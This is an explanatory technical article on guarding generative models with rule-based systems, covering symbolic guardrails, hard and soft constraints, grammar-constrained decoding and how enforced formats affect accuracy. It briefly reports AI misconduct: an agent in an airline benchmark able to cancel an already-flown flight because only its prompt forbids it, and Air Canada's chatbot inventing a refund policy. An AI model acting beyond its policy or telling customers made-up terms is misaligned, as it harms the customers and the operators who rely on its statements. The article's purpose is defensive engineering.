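# Combining generative models with rule-based constraint systems: guardrails, formal verification of outputs and the cost in performance

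## Generators, rules and the ways they can be joined

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from examples to produce new text, code, images, plans or actions. A rule-based constraint system is a program that applies explicit rules, written in a formal language, and works out what follows from them. When the two are combined, the model produces proposals and the rule-based system determines which are accepted. The field that studies such combinations is called neurosymbolic AI, after neural networks and symbolic logic. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026), a tutorial on large language models (LLMs) and solvers, summarizes the approach as "let the LLM propose, let the solver check". For instance, an airline's chatbot may draft any reply to a customer who wants a refund, while a separate program applies the fare rules to determine whether to issue the refund.

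The generator is the learned model that proposes an output. It may be a language model, a diffusion model (which refines random noise into an image or a path), or a controller trained to choose an action in each state. The policy is the written set of rules that outputs or actions must obey. A guard is a procedure that inspects a proposal and passes or blocks it. Formalization is the translation of the policy from ordinary language into logic, and any guarantee from a guard applies only to the policy as translated. Rules can also make a system less useful, and it matters how much of that loss comes from the rule itself and how much from poor enforcement.

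### Why a likely output carries no guarantee

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities. Training makes text that resembles the training data more probable, but nothing in the procedure sets the probability of a forbidden sequence to exactly zero. *Artificial Rosetta Stone* (2026), a study of reconstructing raga melodies, makes this point about neural generators in general.

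Cleaner data would not fix this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives errors from the statistical objective of pretraining even where the training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. (There are exceptions, such as a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.)

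Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, contrast high accuracy, which describes average performance, with certification, which applies to a single output. A system that decides 10,000 refunds with 99.9% accuracy gets about ten wrong, and the score can't be used to identify them. Accuracy also depends on the test conditions. Kong and colleagues cite SATNet, a neural network that solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in but 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34, although the rules were the same.

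A model that completes a task once may fail it on the next run. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once in five runs on 36 tasks, but in all five runs on only 15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on 9. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They turned off deliberate randomness where possible, but runs still differed because of factors such as rounding and server load.

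### Neural and symbolic guardrails

One response is to have a second model judge the first. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes such a judge, a language model that reads an input and a list of policies written in plain prose, then gives a verdict on each policy. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such guardrails neural and their reasoning inductive, because their verdicts generalize from training examples. A symbolic guardrail is deductive. For example, if refunds require a purchase within the last 24 hours and this purchase is 30 hours old, the guardrail denies the refund. The same facts always yield the same verdict, and an engineer can prove in advance what the guardrail will do.

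Neural judges share the unreliability they are supposed to correct. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model applied four policies to about 200 cases and called 77% of them violations, while two human annotators, both co-authors of the paper, found 20%. The model raised 121 false alarms and missed 4 real violations. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that judges also changed verdicts when researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning, and that the size of this effect varied by model. Rewording a policy doesn't affect a deductive engine once the formalization is fixed, but the wording may well influence whoever writes the formalization.

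Rules also fail when nobody has expressed what matters as a checkable fact. On a set of attacks that depended mostly on intent, *AgentTrust* (2026) measured 48.1% accuracy for fixed rules and between 83.6% and 85.2% for four language-model judges. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, illustrates this limit with an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can enforce a daily cap on transfers by adding up amounts, but only a fallible judge can estimate whether an email contains personal information.

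Grounding means deciding which of the facts named in a rule hold in a given case, and this step often brings a neural network back into the system. Kong and colleagues describe NeurASP, in which a network reads the digits in a picture of a Sudoku and a logic engine fills in the rest. The finished grid satisfies every constraint given the digits as read, but if the network misreads a 1 as a 7, any solution the engine finds is for a different puzzle.

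Systems that check outputs with both rules and a model must settle which prevails when they disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that a mechanical rejection should override a model's approval, and never the reverse. The model can still block outputs that pass the rules, but its mistakes can't undo anything the rules guarantee.

### The symbolic tools

Five families of tool do most of the deductive work. The examples below apply each to airline refunds.

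| Tool | One-line example | What the program determines |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | `decision → "refund" or "no refund"` | Whether a string has a permitted form |
| Logic program | `refund(T) :- age_hours(T, H), H =< 24.` | Which conclusions follow from facts and if-then rules |
| SMT solver | `refund = 180 − fee, fee ≥ 25, refund > 160` | Whether any values meet all the conditions (here none do) |
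| Temporal logic | No refund until the customer's identity is confirmed | Whether events come in a permitted order |
| Proof checker | `example (p f : Nat) : p - f ≤ p := Nat.sub_le p f` | Whether a written proof establishes its statement |

A grammar constrains the form of an output but can't check it against facts such as the current time or an account balance. Logic programs, written in languages such as Prolog, Datalog or answer set programming, derive conclusions from facts, and their rules can refer to themselves. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), uses this recursion to trace whether an action depends on an earlier event through any number of intermediate steps. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logic with arithmetic and other data types. It either finds values that satisfy the constraints or proves that there are none.

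The last line of the table is in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and states that a price minus a fee never exceeds the price. A proof checker only verifies each step of a proof, which is usually far easier than finding the proof, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies Lean to guardrails for agents, which are language models that can operate other software.

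### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint removes an output from consideration. A soft constraint charges for it. With soft constraints a system looks for the output *y* with the highest

value(*y*) − *w* × violations(*y*),

where *w* is the weight of the rule. Let *w* be 5. An output worth 10 that breaks the rule once scores 5, so it loses to a lawful output worth 6 and beats a lawful output worth 4. In general the rule gives way whenever breaking it gains more than *w*. That is right for preferences, such as offering a voucher before cash, and wrong for a prohibition.

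Penalties applied during training are soft constraints. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A penalty steers the model toward following the rules but permits trade-offs, and by itself it guarantees nothing about future outputs. An explicit check when the model is used can provide that guarantee. Scoring schemes can also treat rules as soft or hard. *ADMITBench* (2026), which evaluates the advice language models give in industrial settings, withholds any overall ranking after one hard failure, so high marks elsewhere cannot compensate for it.

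Hard enforcement also makes the guarantee independent of the quality of the model. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) presents a method that steers a language model with estimates of how likely each partial text is to end up satisfying a pattern. The paper proves that every text the method returns fits the pattern, and that poor estimates can only reduce the quality of the text. The proof assumes that at least one permitted token with positive probability remains at every step. If none remains, the method returns no output.

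### Sound, permissive and exact guards

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define three properties of a guard in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output the generator can produce, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Either soundness or permissiveness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive. Achieving both is harder, and for some policies no algorithm can do it.

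Terminology varies between fields. Ray uses "transparent" to mean roughly what Amer and colleagues call "permissive". *ChopChop* (2025), which covers constraining a model during generation, calls a method "complete" if every text that satisfies the constraint still has some chance of being generated.

Real guards are seldom fully permissive. Recall measures how permissive a guard is, as the share of acceptable outputs that it accepts. If 900 of 1,000 proposed refunds are proper and the guard passes 810 of those 900, its recall is 90%. Recall does not measure soundness, because the same guard might also pass some of the 100 improper refunds.

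Coverage is the share of important rules that the symbolic system can express and enforce. If an airline has ten such rules and encodes seven, a guard that enforces those seven exactly still lets through every violation of the other three. A rule about tone, or about whether the customer "explicitly" asked for compensation, is hard to encode, although Hong and colleagues judged 74% of the requirements in three agent benchmarks to be enforceable. A claim of zero violations therefore means little unless the reader knows which rules it covers.

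### One refund rule, enforced in five places

American Airlines' *Basic Economy* page gives passengers 24 hours from first purchase to cancel for a refund, if they booked at least 2 days before departure. A natural formalization is

refund allowed if and only if (now − purchase ≤ 24 hours) and (departure − purchase ≥ 48 hours).

Writing the refund rule as a formula requires deciding how to count time. Someone who books at six on Monday evening for a nine o'clock flight on Wednesday morning has booked two calendar days ahead but only 39 hours ahead. A guard can therefore enforce its formula exactly and still deny a refund the airline meant to give. The choice of policy also matters. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, federal rules require airlines to offer either a 24-hour refund or a 24-hour hold, and only for tickets bought at least seven days ahead.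 A guard built from the federal rule would turn away people whom the airline's own rule covers.

A rule can act on each token as the model generates it. Suppose a passenger who bought a ticket 30 hours ago asks a chatbot for a refund, and the chatbot must fill in a field marked "decision". Before each token, a program excludes any token that would make a permitted entry impossible. The only permitted entry for this passenger is "no refund", so the field can never hold anything else. The text outside the field remains unconstrained unless the rule covers it too.

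Alternatively, a solver computes the answer. The language model extracts the purchase and departure times from the conversation, and the solver derives the decision from them. Szeider gives a harder example of this approach, in which a language model was asked for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals. The model wrote the constraints in MiniZinc, a language for such problems, and the solver returned a route of 1,564 km and confirmed that no shorter one exists. That confirmation applies only to the problem as the model wrote it. In the refund case, if the model extracted the wrong purchase time, the solver would apply the rules correctly but reach the wrong decision.

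A third arrangement checks the claims in the model's finished reply against the policy. This can catch promises that the policy doesn't support. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, invented a refund policy, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. But checking prose requires translating it into logic first, and the translation can be wrong.

Agents act by calling tools, such as a function that cancels a booking. A guard on that function can check the purchase time in the airline's database and refuse the call if the cancellation breaks the rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline desk where the software enforces some restrictions and others appear only in the model's instructions. Hong and colleagues point out that in a successor to that benchmark, an agent can cancel a flight the customer has already taken, because only the prompt forbids it. Incorrect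 charges and refunds were the most frequent violation in the customer-service tests of Rabanser and colleagues. A guard on the tool call can block these whatever the model has told the customer, but it would not have helped Air Canada, whose trouble began with what its chatbot said.

Last, the rule can limit a physical action. For example, an airport kiosk might use a trained controller to pay refunds in cash. A shield, which restricts a controller to actions computed in advance to be safe, would remove "open the cash drawer" from the available actions whenever the ticket is more than 24 hours old. Robots and vehicles use shields to avoid collisions, where Marra and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment.

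### What enforcement costs

Suppose a generator can produce five outputs, worth 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3 to the user. The rule forbids the output worth 10. A cautious guard blocks it and also, wrongly, blocks the 9. Three outputs could still pass, but the generator proposes the 6 and stops there, never reaching the 8. The user gets 6 where the best unconstrained output was worth 10. The difference is the optimality loss, and it splits as follows:

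(10 − 9) + (9 − 8) + (8 − 6) = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

The rule itself accounts for 1, which no engineering can recover while the rule stands. Over-blocking accounts for another 1, which a more permissive guard would restore. Poor search accounts for the remaining 2. This half of the loss does not depend on which outputs are permitted or blocked, so relaxing the rule would be a poor way to address it.

The split can be calculated for any sound guard by subtracting in turn the value of the best permitted output, the best output the guard would pass, and the output actually delivered. Recall is a poor substitute for the middle term. The guard above accepts three of four acceptable outputs, a recall of 75%. If it had wrongly blocked the 3 instead of the 9, its recall would be the same, but over-blocking would have caused no loss of value.

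Comparing scores before and after adding a guard is also a poor way to measure this loss. If the generator would have produced the output scoring 6 without the guard, adding it doesn't change the score, yet the loss against the best output is still 4. The guard can even improve the search. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message explaining why a call failed helps an agent find a permitted alternative.

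The sum does not capture every drawback. The system may deliver no answer because the guard blocks every proposal or the solver runs out of time. How serious this is depends on the setting, since a clerk can take over a refund request but a vehicle in traffic still has to act.

Constraint systems also add delay, but symbolic methods are not always slower than the alternatives. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), a guard built on an editable tree of policies took 1.33 seconds on average to review an ordinary task, against 4.80 seconds for a separate language-model judge. It also completed fewer ordinary tasks, about 80% against 89%, though with 64 tasks the difference may be due to chance. A solver's speed depends heavily on how the problem is formulated. Szeider notes that adding one constraint can cut solving time from days to seconds, and that finding it takes expertise.

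Writing the rules also takes labour. Szeider remarks that almost no one can write the constraints that define a "fair" timetable, though anyone can describe one. Hong and colleagues left ten enforceable medical rules unwritten because they had no medical expert to supply details such as the proper dosage units for each drug. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) argues that hand-written rules do not scale to the breadth of real policies, and uses a language model to translate policy documents into Cedar, a formal language for permissions. This saves labour, but the rules then depend on how the model interprets the policy, and a guard will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

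## Blocking invalid tokens while a model writes

Grammar-constrained decoding enforces a grammar token by token, as in the refund chatbot's "decision" field. Developers use it mostly to get JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read.

### From parser state to next token

A parser is a program that works out how a text fits a grammar. In constrained decoding, it follows the model's output token by token, and its state records what the grammar still permits. The decoder uses that state to compute the allowed tokens, which are those that leave at least one valid way to complete the text. It masks every other token by setting its probability to zero, then renormalizes by dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. The decoder picks a token from the adjusted distribution, the parser updates its state, and the cycle repeats. The model can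 stop only where the grammar allows the text to end.

For example, suppose the decision field can contain only "refund" or "no refund", and the model's probabilities for the first token are 60% for "yes", 30% for "no" and 10% for "refund". The mask removes "yes", and renormalizing raises "no" to 75% and "refund" to 25%.

Tokens rarely coincide with the words of a grammar, which makes it harder to track which tokens are valid. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model writing `(bvand s t)`, a formula in a small language for operations on bits. After the tokens `(`, `b` and `v`, the parser has received no complete word since the bracket, so its state has not changed. But the lexer, which assembles characters into words, has already narrowed the options to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. The next token must therefore begin with "a", "l" or "o".

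These steps run at every token, and older implementations slowed generation considerably. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, predicted that a JSON constraint would at least halve a modern server's throughput. The measured slowdown was a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 across two models and two batch sizes.

The guarantee covers only finished texts. A valid ending remains reachable at every step, but the model may run out of tokens first. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that masking raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%.

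Output in a valid form can still have the wrong content. Verma tested this on tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B already produced valid JSON every time, and enforcing the schema (the list of required fields and their types) left its share of correct calls at 55.5%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. The model had probably already got the content of those extra calls right but written it in a form the parser rejected.

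### How masking distorts the model's choices

Write *p*(*t* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives to token *t* after the text *x*. Masking draws the next token from

masked(*t* | *x*) = *p*(*t* | *x*) / *A*(*x*) for every allowed *t*,

where *A*(*x*) is the total probability of the tokens allowed after *x*. The natural target is the model's own distribution conditioned on validity. It takes the model's probabilities for complete texts, drops the invalid texts and rescales the rest:

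target(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / *Z* for every valid *y*,

where *Z* is the total probability of all valid texts. If the model gives one valid text twice the probability of another, the target preserves that ratio. Masking often doesn't.

Özgü and colleagues show this with strings of five binary digits. Their grammar permits 17 strings, which are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model picks each digit by a fair coin toss, each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32, and the target gives each valid string probability 1/17.

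Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Both digits are allowed at the start, so the mask doesn't affect the first toss. If that toss is 0, the mask allows only 0s after it, so the string is always 00000. The other 16 strings each have a probability of 1/32.

Multiplying the steps together shows where the error arises. Under masking, a complete text has probability

*p*(*y*) / (*A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ),

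where each *A* is the allowed probability at one step along that text's own path. The target divides every text by the same *Z*, whereas masking divides each text by a different number. For 11010 every *A* is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. For 00000 the five values are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, their product is 1/16, and 1/32 divided by 1/16 is 1/2. Masking thus inflates the texts along whose path it had to remove the most probability.

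This distortion arises because the mask checks only whether the text so far can still end validly, and a lone 0 can. The mask doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach a valid ending, which happens 1 time in 16 after a 0 and every time after a 1. The guard in this example blocks exactly the 15 forbidden strings and leaves all 17 permitted ones possible, so the distortion comes entirely from how it enforces the rule.

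### Repairs and their price

The missing quantity is the chance that the model, writing without a mask from a given point, would end up with a valid text. Call this chance *c*. The correct weight for each next token is

*p*(*t* | *x*) × *c*(*x* followed by *t*).

In the example, *c* is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The weights are 1/2 × 1/16 and 1/2 × 1, which renormalize to the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17. For a real grammar, computing *c* exactly would mean summing the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations.

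Rejection sampling avoids the calculation. The model writes without constraints, and if a checker finds the text invalid, the text is discarded and the model starts again. The accepted texts follow the target distribution exactly. With the five-digit grammar, this takes about two attempts on average. But when Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 attempts fitted the grammar (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025).

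In 2024 Park and colleagues introduced ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), which learns *c* from earlier outputs. It starts by assuming that *c* is 1 everywhere, which amounts to plain masking, and lowers its estimate for a prefix whenever it finds invalid continuations of that prefix. With the five-digit grammar, ASAp samples correctly after one visit to 00000, because it finds that half the probability falls on invalid tokens at each of four steps and sets *c* after a 0 to 1/16. Real grammars have far more prefixes, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than samples from plain masking.

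Their own method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which improves a valid text by repeated small revisions. It starts from a masked output *w*, keeps an opening portion of random length, and regenerates the rest under the mask to get a new text *w′*. The new text replaces the old one with probability

min(1, [*p*(*w′*) × *q*(*w* | *w′*)] / [*p*(*w*) × *q*(*w′* | *w*)]),

where *q*(*b* | *a*) is the chance of proposing text *b* when the current text is *a*. The unknown *Z* appears in both halves of the fraction and cancels. If each revision of a five-digit string starts from scratch, the chain always accepts a move away from 00000 and accepts a move to it one time in 16. The probability of 00000 drops from 50% to 27% after one revision and to 7% after five, on its way to 1/17, or 5.9%. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distribution moves steadily toward the target and that every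 intermediate text is valid. But each revision means generating more text, and the user pays for this with every output.

SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, trains a small classifier in advance to estimate *c*. For training data, they had a model write 1,000 texts without a mask and recorded the parser state, lexer state and chosen token at each step, along with whether the finished text was valid. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the classifier's estimate. Since SHIM never restores a token that the mask has removed, a poor estimate can't make an output invalid. Fitting the classifier takes five minutes at most, but each new grammar or language model needs its own.

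They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about bits. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. (For masking in the five-digit example, it is 0.47, using natural logarithms.) The table gives averages over the grammars.

| Method | Divergence from target | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
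| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM using the next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic-regression version was faster than masking alone, probably because it avoided early choices that force the model to generate many extra tokens. ASAp might have caught up with more samples, but it was too slow for the researchers to run to convergence. In a smaller test of speed alone, MCMC took between 2.4 and 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output.

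On three of four database queries, the logistic-regression version came closer to the target than masking did. On the fourth, the only one that combined several tables, it increased the divergence from 0.251 to 0.375. With the full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output, while SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds.

These figures measure fidelity to the model, and if the model is usually wrong, a faithful sample usually will be too. Fidelity matters most when the user wants many varied outputs, as in the SQLite task, where the scripts are meant to test different parts of the program. Someone who wants one good answer may be better off changing the model.

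*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that puts most of its probability on "great" and "huge", neither of which the grammar permits. Among the permitted words, "real" is slightly more probable than "major", and picking it leads to "real disaster" instead of the correct "major success". To address this, the paper uses reinforcement learning on valid outputs, with a reward that needs no labelled answers. An output scores well if the original model gives it high probability and could also reconstruct the input from it.

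Over three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, this training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points compared with masking and taking the most probable token at each step, with no increase in the compute needed to run the model. Both parts of the reward are necessary, since the largest model's score at finding names in text fell from 0.752 to 0.597 when it was trained on reconstruction alone. Beam search, which tracks several partial outputs at once and takes about three times as much compute to run, still did better on that task without any training. The model also has to be retrained whenever the grammar changes.

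### From syntax to types

A grammar can't catch every error that stops a program from compiling. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, a function that is declared to return a number but returns text is grammatical but contains a type error. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 94% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript are type errors and 6% are syntax errors.

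Mündler and colleagues extended constrained decoding to types in 2025. After each candidate token, a parser and a type checker determine whether the unfinished program can still become well-typed. If it can't, the decoder tries another token. They aimed to prevent compilation errors and, as a by-product, produce more working programs.

Biagiola and colleagues retested the method on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with ten runs per setting. The constraint reduced compilation errors for weaker models. At the highest temperature, which controls randomness, 92.0% of CodeLlama-34B's programs compiled with the constraint and 85.5% without it. But the share of programs that passed all their tests was lower with the constraint in every setting, and significantly lower in all but two. For Qwen-2.5-32B on HumanEval at low temperature, it fell from 82.3% to 72.3%. This model's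 compilation rate also fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%.

The type checker rejects some valid programs. It doesn't support imports, user-defined types or forward references, which are calls to functions defined later in the program. Of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without the constraint, the checker would have rejected 982, so its recall was about 77%.

In a task to count even and odd palindromes, the unconstrained model called a function named `isPalindrome`, which it defined afterwards. With the constraint, the decoder blocked that name after the model had written `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then wrote a helper function that nothing called, and the resulting program compiled but was wrong. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

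The restriction still allowed a correct program, for instance one with the palindrome test written inside the loop. But it took effect only after the model had committed to a name, and the decoder had no way to go back. This is a failure of search, and widening the rule is only one way to fix it.

### A missing space

Biagiola and colleagues then isolated the effect in TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They had three models write 100 files, ten times each, first without a constraint and then with a grammar that accepts all of TOML's syntax. They also tried grammars that each lacked one feature. The table gives the percentage of files that matched the reference.

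| Model | No constraint | Full grammar | No space before "=" | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 | 62.5 |

The full grammar helped the smallest model a great deal but did not help the largest, because the largest made almost no syntax errors without it. The grammar also did not prevent all invalid files, since a file that defines the same key twice is still grammatical. Such conflicts accounted for 66 of the 102 invalid files that Qwen-2.5-32B wrote without a constraint.

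Forbidding the space before the equals sign doesn't change what a TOML file can express, but it lowered the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. The model ran out of time or tokens in 97% of its runs. Forbidding comments made no difference to any of the three models. The damage from a constraint therefore depends less on how much it excludes than on whether it excludes something the model nearly always writes. A designer could easily miss this when reading the grammar.

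Alignment here means the overlap between the programs the model tends to write, those the constraint permits and those the language allows. Besides widening the constraint, one can train the model to stay within it. Two models were trained with a reward for writing TypeScript that the type checker accepts. Qwen-2.5-32B's HumanEval score with the constraint rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, compared with 82.0% without it. Gemma-2-2B scored almost the same with the constraint (32.1%) as without it (32.8%), but mainly because its unconstrained score had dropped by about 3 points. The training problems came from the same sets as the test problems, so gains on new problems may be smaller. Type checking also doesn't prove that a program meets its specification, which requires full program verification.

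### Diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right, and masking relies on that. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills in several positions at once, over a series of steps, so masking each position separately does not guarantee valid text. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) give the example of a rule that a two-character text must be a number. Both "1." and ".1" qualify, so a decimal point is acceptable in either position, but a model that fills the positions independently may write "..".

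Dang and Ermon's method represents the rule as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text and accepts or rejects it. Each valid text corresponds to a path that ends in an accepting state. The algorithm works backward from the accepting states, adding up the probability of all valid ways to finish from each state, then uses those totals to sample a path. This provides the look-ahead that ordinary masking lacks. The calculation is feasible because, within one step, the model's predictions for different positions are independent. To avoid going through the positions one by one, as a naive version must, the algorithm samples the state at the midpoint first and then treats the two halves the same way in parallel. With this approach, 1,024 positions take about 10 rounds.

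On a test of function calls, the method raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model chose the most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. The method added less than 5% to the running time. The guarantee covers only rules that a finite automaton can express, which excludes brackets nested to unlimited depth. Sampling is exact within each step but not over the whole series of steps. Diffusion models that produce continuous values, such as positions along a path, need a different technique, projection.

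### What an enforced format costs in accuracy

Several researchers have found that asking for JSON instead of plain text can change whether an answer is right, but they disagree about why.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Models answered the same questions in free text, then with a prompt that requested a format, then with that prompt and a mask that enforced the format. The questions covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. A correct answer counted even if its format was broken. Six models with downloadable weights averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% with the request alone and 55.7% with both the request and the mask. The request caused nearly three quarters of the loss. Three closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4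 nano) lost no accuracy on average from the request.

Verma made the same three-way comparison for JSON on 200 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K set, with five runs per condition, and found the reverse. Asking for JSON helped two of the three models. Adding the mask then lowered the three models' scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points.

| Study and questions | Model | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
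|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, all questions and formats | Average of six | 61.5 | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| Lee and colleagues, competition mathematics, JSON | Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Verma, grade-school mathematics, JSON | Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Verma, grade-school mathematics, JSON | gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Verma, grade-school mathematics, JSON | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

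*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) proposes that formatting and reasoning share a model's limited capacity, so formatting causes a model to drop solution steps only when it is near its limit. Fan tested four closed models without a grammar mask, using a long schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. On GSM8K, the schema changed accuracy by at most 4 points. On 100 of the hardest problems from a competition set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the schema, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with it and GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%.

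The long prompt explains only part of this. When Fan requested the same information in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7% and GPT-4o mini 53.7%. A short schema with one field for reasoning did not significantly lower either model's score.

### Why the studies disagree

Lee and Verma both tested Qwen3-8B. Asking for JSON lowered its score by 9 points on Lee's competition mathematics and raised it by 4 on Verma's grade-school problems, so a difference between models can't fully explain why their results differ. Difficulty is the most likely explanation, since Fan also found hardly any loss on the grade-school set. Verma's questions were probably too easy to show how much asking for JSON can lower scores.

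Findings on the mask conflict partly because of averaging. Lee and colleagues' figure of 1.6 points is an average over four formats and three kinds of question. For JSON on competition mathematics alone, the mask lowered their six models' scores by 4.3 points on average, and SmolLM3-3B's by 10.9. Among their closed models, GPT-5.4 nano scored 88.9% on mathematics in free text and about 59 points less when a mask enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars. A mask therefore lowers scores slightly for most models and greatly for a few. With only three models, one large drop is enough to make the mask look like the main cause.

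It isn't clear why Llama-3.1-8B was such a case. A schema can lower scores if it leaves no room for intermediate reasoning. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the schema had only an answer field. But Qwen3-8B scored 93.9% under the same schema as Llama, which would be surprising if that schema had prevented intermediate reasoning altogether.

Length limits account for another contradiction. Haiku 4.5 lost no points in Lee's tests but 36 in Fan's. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, and Haiku reached that limit on 49% of its JSON answers. With 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, its score recovered to 84.0%, within 5 points of its free-text score. Verma found and corrected a similar artifact. In a first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text because its long reasoning hit the token limit before it reached an answer.

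Truncation doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's result, since the model never hit the token limit and gained only 2 points from a larger limit. Fan's account of competition for capacity is plausible for that model, though capacity is hard to determine in advance. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in free text, and Fan infers Sonnet's spare capacity from its much shorter solutions, which had a median of 94 tokens against Haiku's 665. The evidence that strong models are unaffected also has a problem. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model, but if that change lowered scores only under the long schema, Sonnet would still be sensitive to format.

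Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in any of these studies, scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Pooling the AIME results with those from a science test gives *p* = 0.02, but Fan chose to pool them only after seeing the results.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

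If accuracy drops because the model reasons and formats at the same time, separating the two tasks should prevent the drop. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer in a second call. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. The mask can be applied during the second call, so the output is still guaranteed to follow the format. With JSON enforced, Qwen3-32B scored 9.8 points below free text on competition mathematics when it used one call, and 1.0 point above free text when it used two.

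Their data also suggest why this works. Formatted answers were shorter than free-text answers 71% of the time, and correct answers became wrong most often where the format had changed the length most. That fits Fan's account better than it fits a theory of distorted sampling. In Fan's own version, where the model reasoned in prose and then wrote the JSON in the same reply, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini about 87%.

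Models that reason in a hidden scratchpad get the same separation without a second call. Lee and colleagues found that using the scratchpad improved results for 43 of the 72 combinations, by more on average than the two-call method did. It made results worse for 11, mostly on logic puzzles.

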